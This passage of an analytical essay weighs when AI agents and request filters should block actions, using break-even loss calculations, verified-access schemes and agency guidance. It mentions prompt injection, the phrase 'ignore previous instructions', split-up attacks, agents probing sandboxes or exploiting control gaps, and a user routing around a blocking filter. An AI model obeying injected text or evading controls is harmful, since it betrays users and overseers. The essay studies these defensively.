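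It also depends on people to assign the ratings, and experts sometimes disagreed, for example about whether extracting data from a Windows password database takes a beginner's skill or several years' experience. A hosted model would need a classifier to rate requests, and the classifier would also make errors. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating each request separately can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

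Ignoring a request's stated purpose prevents attackers from using their easiest trick, which is to lie about it, but also means that a defender's honest explanation doesn't count. Hugging Face's investigators would have scored no better for telling the truth. Campbell and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, that models pay more attention to intent and authorisation, but they specify that authorisation should reach the model as a signal from the surrounding system and not just as text in a prompt. Linder and colleagues compatibly suggest that the developer check who users are and apply a looser policy to those it has verified.

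### Verified access and what it costs

Anthropic runs two such schemes besides Project Glasswing. Its Cyber Verification Program is for people whose legitimate security work the filters obstruct, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations models with looser biology safeguards. Verification directly addresses the problem in the base-rate example. If only professionals with a confirmed identity can use the less restricted model, a much smaller share of the requests it receives should be harmful, so the developer can set a higher threshold for blocking.

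In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code in November to look for security problems in a product he was responsible for. It found one that could be fixed with a single line of code, but then the filter intervened. He complains that getting an exemption from the filter would have taken several business days and required him to provide an identity document and give up any special limit on how long Anthropic keeps his data, with no guarantee of approval. He used GLM 5.3 instead, which confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the result.

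This is one angry user's account, and part of it may depend on the model. Verified users can get Opus 5 with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and Anthropic says the model is compatible with zero data retention, meaning the company doesn't store a customer's requests. But Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, whoever the customer is. It says it won't train models on the data, and that it needs the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to reduce false positives. Retention therefore addresses the weakness that GTG-1002 exploited, but a hospital or law firm may be unable to accept it.

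The engineer acted much like employees who evade a rule that blocks their work, except that he didn't have to break any rule because he could easily switch to a capable alternative. Anthropic could then no longer see what a legitimate user was doing, and it lost the chance to learn from having mistakenly blocked him.

Verified users may also have to use an older model. As of October 2026, Anthropic offered Opus 5 through the cyber programme but not the newer Opus 5.5. The life sciences programme admits organisations, which is a problem for students or independent researchers who have a good reason to ask about virology but no institution to vouch for them.

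Identity checks also have technical limits. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An attacker who stole a verified user's account would also get that user's looser filter.

Delay matters most to someone already under attack. Hugging Face analysed its logs in hours, but the engineer said an application for less restricted help takes days. A company that wants this help during an incident has to apply beforehand, which favours large firms with security departments over the many small ones that think about it only after a break-in.

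## How to decide when restriction is warranted

A developer setting a default for a type of action can compare the average loss from allowing it with the average loss from blocking it. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *L* the loss from allowing a harmful action, and *C* the loss from blocking a legitimate one.

Allowing the action costs *L* if it turns out to be harmful and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is *pL*. Blocking it costs *C* if it was legitimate and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is cheaper when

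*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The fraction on the right is the break-even probability. Suppose a wrongly blocked command costs a developer $5 in lost time, and a harmful one costs $5,000. The break-even probability is 5/5,005, or about 0.1%. The developer should therefore block the command even if 499 of every 500 like it are harmless.

The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of the two losses. It is about 9% if *L* is ten times *C*, and about 1% if *L* is a hundred times *C*. Two people can therefore agree about how likely harm is and still choose opposite defaults, because one is thinking of losing an afternoon and the other of losing a database. The developer can also change the ratio. A tested backup that cuts the loss from $5,000 to $50 raises the break-even probability from 0.1% to 9.1%, and setting up that backup may be easier than proving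 that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

### When it pays to ask

The system could instead hold the action and ask a reviewer. Let *Q* be the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay, and let *m* be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves by mistake. If the reviewer never refuses legitimate work, the total expected cost is *Q* + *mpL*. The table uses the same losses of $5 and $5,000, with *Q* set at $1.

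| Probability of harm | Allow | Block | Ask a perfect reviewer (*m* = 0) | Ask a reviewer who misses 90% (*m* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.50 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $1.45 |
| 0.1% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $5.50 |
| 1% | $50.00 | $4.95 | $1.00 | $46.00 |
| 90% | $4,500.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $4,051.00 |

Asking a perfect reviewer costs $1 whatever the probability *p*. That is cheaper than allowing when *p* is above 0.02% and cheaper than blocking when *p* is below 80%, so asking is the best choice between those two values. Asking the careless reviewer is cheaper than allowing only when *p* is above 0.2%, and cheaper than blocking only when *p* is below about 0.09%. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so asking this reviewer is never the best choice.

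Asking is most useful at the break-even point, where allowing and blocking both cost *CL* / (*C* + *L*), or just under $5 in this example. If it doesn't pay there, it doesn't pay anywhere. It therefore has a place only if

*Q* < (1 − *m*) × *CL* / (*C* + *L*).

With *Q* at $1, the reviewer must miss fewer than about 80% of harmful actions. The people in Yan's study who reviewed every action would meet this standard, since they missed about 40%, but Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands, would not. Real reviewers also refuse some legitimate work, and if they refuse a share *f* of it, asking costs a further *f*(1 − *p*)*C*.

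Engineers worked out the basic logic long before LLMs. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* considers pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters, which can either name a character or reject it and leave it for someone else to deal with. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of *t*, the machine should reject whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 1 − *t*. With only two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least one half, so rejecting is worthwhile only if *t* is less than one half.

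Chow gave every rejection the same fixed penalty, as if the reviewer never made mistakes. His rule also requires accurate probabilities. A classifier may be wrong about requests it scores at 0.3 far more or less often than the score suggests, so a developer needs to check its scores against real outcomes before using them as *p*.

### When nobody knows the probability

Rare harms leave few records from which to estimate *p*, and test sets make harm look more common than it is. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent actions produce no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *p* is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 similar actions with no harm.

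If a harmful action could cost $500,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.001%, and the developer would need to observe about 300,000 harmless actions to be confident that the risk is lower than that. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm and that future actions will resemble past ones. For the most serious harms, a developer will rarely have enough evidence to justify a permissive default this way and would do better to reduce the possible loss.

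Often the most a developer can give is a range. Suppose *p* lies somewhere between 0.01% and 1%, with losses of $5 and $5,000 as before. The range includes the break-even point, so the formula doesn't determine which choice is cheaper:

| | If *p* = 0.01% | If *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | $0.50 | $50.00 |
| Block | $5.00 | $4.95 |

One way to decide is to compare the worst expected cost of each option, which is $50 for allowing and $5 for blocking. Another is minimax regret, which means picking the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option would have cost. The maximum regret is $4.50 for blocking and $45.05 for allowing, so both methods favour blocking.

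If the action is urgent and wrongly blocking it costs $500, the break-even probability rises to 9.1%, above every value of *p* the developer considers possible. Allowing the action is then cheaper, although the developer knows no more about *p* than before. Uncertainty about *p* is therefore not in itself a reason to block.

The two methods can also give different answers. If a wrong block costs $40, blocking still has the lower worst expected cost ($40 compared with $50), but allowing has the lower maximum regret ($10.40 compared with $39.50). With only two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the probability range in the original formula. The midpoint here is about 0.5%, which is below the break-even probability of about 0.8%, so both favor allowing.

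Developers therefore need evidence for the ends of the range too. If a cautious developer raised the upper limit from 1% to 20% "to be safe", the midpoint would be about 10%, and minimax regret would favour blocking even in the urgent case. The exact range matters less when a good reviewer is available. In the original example, asking a perfect reviewer who charges $1 would never cost more than 50 cents above the best choice.

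### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the decision as final, but a developer can often wait and learn more. In their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop land when nobody could restore it afterwards. They showed that keeping the land undeveloped has an additional value, because the owner can still develop it after learning more about what it is worth in that state. This holds even for a decision-maker who is not risk-averse.

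The same reasoning applies to the "results-old" directory from the first section. Suppose keeping the directory for good would cost $20 in storage, losing the only copy of the measurements would cost $5,000, and there is a 0.1% chance that the directory holds the only copy. The expected cost is $5 for deleting it and almost $20 for keeping it, so deletion is the better choice under the formula. But if a colleague who knows what is in the directory returns tomorrow, and waiting a day costs $1, the developer saves $4 on average by waiting to ask.

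The value of waiting depends on someone learning something in the meantime. If nobody will know more tomorrow, waiting costs the developer $1 and leaves the same choice to make. Waiting can also be the irreversible option, as with the stolen account that an agent needed permission to disable.

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but attackers adapt to the rule. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can rephrase a prompt injection in endless ways. A low success rate for last month's attacks is weak evidence that the filter will stop an attack written by someone who has studied it.

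He recommends limits that don't depend on an LLM's judgement. A developer should assume that an attacker who can inject a prompt could use any of the agent's tools directly, and plan for the worst result. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that an LLM processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An agent reading email from strangers would then lose access to privileged tools. This restriction would block some useful work, as the earlier tests of information-flow policies showed, but developers wouldn't need to estimate how often attacks succeed.

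Judging actions one at a time can hide losses that build up. Suppose an agent looks up customer addresses, a leaked address does $2 of harm, and a wrongly blocked lookup costs $5. Blocking a lookup is then worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is above 71%, so a developer who considers each lookup alone would allow even quite suspicious ones. But a thief who collects all 50,000 addresses might do far more than $100,000 of damage, because a complete customer list is worth more than its parts. A daily limit on lookups reduces this risk without blocking ordinary ones. The harm from blocking can build up too, since an employee who tolerates one interruption may start evading the rule after fifty.

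Finally, *C* and *L* may fall on different people. Suppose a contract limits what a company must pay a client for a leak to $100, although the client would lose $5,000. If the company counts only its own losses, its break-even probability is 4.8% instead of 0.1%, and it will allow much more than it should. The developer of a request filter may instead set *C* too low and block too much, because the lost afternoon is the biologist's and not its own. Adding up everyone's losses corrects both errors, but doesn't settle whether it is fair for biologists to lose time so that everyone else is protected.

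### The precautionary principle

Some people would reject comparing expected losses when the harm could be catastrophic. An alternative is the precautionary principle, which developed in environmental policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by scientists, lawyers and environmental activists, went further and put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out a potentially harmful activity. A restrictive default also puts the burden of proof on those who want an action allowed.

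Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution itself. Banning a pesticide may protect wildlife but reduce harvests, and delaying a drug protects patients from side effects but leaves their disease untreated. He argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. With an LLM, the attacker who gets working exploit code is easier to picture than the server that stays vulnerable because a defender couldn't get it.

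The philosopher Daniel Steel argued in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. If a merely plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a restriction, then a plausible route from the restriction to equally serious harm is enough to rule it out. Efficiency favours the precaution with the smallest downsides among those that pass the consistency test.

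The principle supports blocking the deletion of "results-old", because deletion could permanently destroy a year's measurements, while a day's delay could hardly cause comparable harm. It doesn't support a rule that stops an agent from disabling a stolen account at night, because the delay could plausibly do as much damage as the action. The company then has to look for a different precaution, such as letting the agent lock the account but not delete it.

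Steel's reply answers the objection that the principle always contradicts itself, but someone still has to decide which harms are equally serious and how plausible a route to harm must be. These judgements resemble the estimates of *L*, *C* and *p* that the principle was supposed to replace. The principle is most useful when *L* is enormous and no amount of data could show that *p* is below the break-even point, as with requests for help making a pandemic virus. Even then, a developer applying the consistency test must consider the vaccine research that a filter might delay. On efficiency grounds, giving verified researchers access is better than blocking everyone if it protects the public equally well.

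### A procedure

These considerations suggest a series of steps for anyone setting a restriction on an agent or a request filter:

1. Name the uncertainty. Whether it concerns the rule, the intent or the model's capability determines who can resolve it.
2. Estimate both losses, including those that fall on other people, and calculate the break-even probability. A rough range for *p* is good enough if all of it lies on one side.
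3. Check what people can undo, and how quickly, after a wrong permission and after a wrong block. This includes testing backups rather than assuming that they work.
4. Choose the narrowest block that prevents the harm. Holding a message to one unfamiliar recipient, for example, is better than switching off email.
5. Provide an appeal. The blocked person needs to know who can lift the block and how long it will take, and the system needs an instruction for when that person doesn't answer.
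6. Log false positives, and check a random sample of the blocks that nobody appealed.
7. Set a date for review and, in line with Herley's proposal, state in advance what evidence would change the rule.

For instance, a developer could decide to lift a block after three months if a review of 3,000 blocked commands finds none that would have done harm. By the rule of thumb above, the probability of harm would then be below about 0.1%. The developer should choose the number before looking at the log, because it is tempting to explain away whatever the log contains after seeing it.

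For a small project, the whole procedure might take ten minutes and fit in a comment beside the rule. A company should spend longer if the rule affects thousands of people or the possible harm is permanent.

### An ambiguous coding rule

Suppose a project's instructions contain the rule "Use pnpm", and the agent wants to install a package with yarn in a documentation folder that has always used yarn. The developer may or may not have meant the rule to cover that folder. If the rule does cover it, the agent's mistake might take $60 worth of time to clean up. If it doesn't, blocking the install uses about $5 worth of the developer's time to read a message and reply.

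The break-even probability that the developer wanted pnpm everywhere is 5/65, or 7.7%. The wording makes that reading fairly likely, so blocking is reasonable, as in ContextCov's strict reading. The system needs to block only the yarn commands that install or change packages. The developer can lift the block by changing the instruction to "Use pnpm, except in the documentation folder", which also removes the ambiguity for the next agent.

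The answer changes if the agent is working overnight and a block would waste a run worth $200, because the break-even probability becomes 77%. The developer could let the agent continue on a separate copy of the code, flag the use of yarn, and decide in the morning whether to keep the result. This risks little because both mistakes are easy to undo.

### An outgoing payment

Suppose a company's agent receives an email with a $5,000 invoice and new bank details, apparently from a regular supplier. The policy lets the agent pay approved suppliers but doesn't mention changed accounts. The agent can't be sure of the sender's intent, because the email may come from a thief who has copied the supplier's style.

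The company might never recover a payment to a thief, so *L* is $5,000. Let *C* be $100, to cover a late fee and an annoyed supplier. The break-even probability is about 2%. If 5% of such emails are fraudulent, paying has an expected cost of $250 and blocking the payment costs $95. An employee could also phone the supplier, using a number the company already had. If the call costs $10 and misses one fraud in twenty, the expected cost of calling is $22.50.

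The phone call works better than an ordinary approval prompt because it provides new information. An employee who sees only the invoice has little more to go on than the agent. The company should hold the transfer to the new account until someone has made the call, and let other payments continue. It should also track the total paid to each new account, since an attacker who learns that the company checks only payments above $1,000 can send several smaller invoices.

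The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by cybersecurity agencies in five countries, describes a similar scenario. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. No alert appears because the actions come from a trusted agent. A hold on new accounts would protect the organisation only if neither the agent nor anyone controlling it could remove the hold or edit the list of known accounts.

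After six months, the company could compare how many frauds it caught with how many genuine changes it delayed. If nearly all the delays affected suppliers who had already confirmed their new details through a secure website, it could exempt those suppliers.

### An urgent malware analysis

A company finds an unfamiliar program on one of its servers and asks an agent to take it apart and list the computers it contacts. The request contains attack code, and the policy is unclear on whether analysing it counts as writing malware.

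An analysis could in principle help an attacker who wants to improve the program, so let *L* again be $5,000. A wrong block delays the company's response, which probably costs more than $500. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, research by the security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that intrusions run by AI agents can go from first access to data theft in minutes. It also cites Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, who says that an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

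Elastic and Nextron sell security products and benefit from a sense of urgency. But even if an intruder took several hours, waiting until the office opened for a decision would do a lot of harm. The agent should go ahead if the chance that the request comes from an attacker is between 0.01% and 1%, well below the break-even probability of 9.1%.

That reasoning applies only to analyzing the program. Running it on a machine with an internet connection could spread the infection, so the agent should work in a sandbox with no outside access. A request to write an improved version has a much larger *L* and would do little for the investigation. The narrowest useful restriction lets the agent read and explain the code but stops it from releasing or extending the malware.

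Containing the intrusion is a separate decision. Disconnecting one laptop is easy to reverse, but shutting down the company's payment system at the wrong time could cost more than the intrusion. The company could authorise the agent in advance to disconnect a laptop and require a named person to approve a payment system shutdown. If a hosted model's own filter might refuse the analysis, the company also needs to arrange verified access or a second model beforehand.

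### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance broadly supports restrictive defaults for agents. In their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and partners including the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to human reviewers. They also recommend that organisations classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require approval before high-impact or hard-to-reverse ones, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The designer or operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

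The impact and likelihood in that classification correspond to *L* and *p*. The agencies give much less attention to *C*, the loss from a wrong block. They recommend that systems keep working partially when some functions fail, and that organisations prioritise reviewing incidents in which a guardrail intervened or a person refused an action. But they provide no method for weighing the legitimate work their safeguards might stop. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

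That is a sensible starting point for a government department that handles sensitive records, but a poor fit for the company with malware on its server, because reading a suspicious program is a sensitive task and waiting for a reviewer gives the intruder more time. In an alert of November 30, 2026, described by MeriTalk, CISA urges organisations to designate people who are authorised to contain an attack, and to practise their response plans. This partly helps. An organisation that follows both documents would still stop the agent when a case is uncertain, but would know in advance whom to call.

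David C, writing for the NCSC, accepts that some risk of prompt injection will remain whatever the developer does. He suggests that if a system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for an LLM, which is a restrictive default for the whole project rather than for single actions. His warning about lists of bad phrases doesn't conflict with the joint guidance, which recommends deny lists as one kind of hard constraint, because his concerns text that reaches the model and the agencies' lists limit what an agent may do. A list of forbidden actions is easier to enforce, although it can have gaps too, like the ban on "rm".

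The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has moved more slowly on detailed rules for agents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a NIST project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST renamed the project after an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". As of October 20, 2026, the project page still listed single agents and groups of agents only as proposed use cases. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February proposal from NIST staff, describes a project on applying identity standards to agents. Better ways to identify agents would help when intent is unclear, but not when nobody can interpret the rule.

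NIST asked companies and researchers for advice on agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies, and its first takeaway was that NIST should extend its existing framework instead of building a new one. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, found wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply but need adapting, and that security concerns were holding back the adoption of agents. If respondents are right about adoption, clear limits that people trust could increase the useful work agents do, and *C* would not fully measure how a restriction affects productivity.

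On October 16, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published more specific US advice in the form of ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend strict network allowlists, access limited to what the task requires, and ways to shut an agent down quickly. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these controls, to assess the risks before starting or resuming a training run, and to go ahead only when their leadership is satisfied.

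The October document also defines a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Recording near-misses would help an organisation estimate *p*, the hardest number in the formula, because it may never see enough serious incidents to estimate *p* from those alone. For example, it could learn from fifty occasions on which an agent tried and failed to leave its sandbox. It would still need to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed, and an attacker might find a route that none of the fifty had tried.

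Companies that sell agents give similar advice. In its guidance for businesses, OpenAI recommends stronger controls as the potential impact increases, and says that untrusted content alone should not be able to authorise consequential actions. Under that rule, the supplier's email could prompt the agent to prepare a payment, but someone would have to confirm the new bank details before the money left the account.
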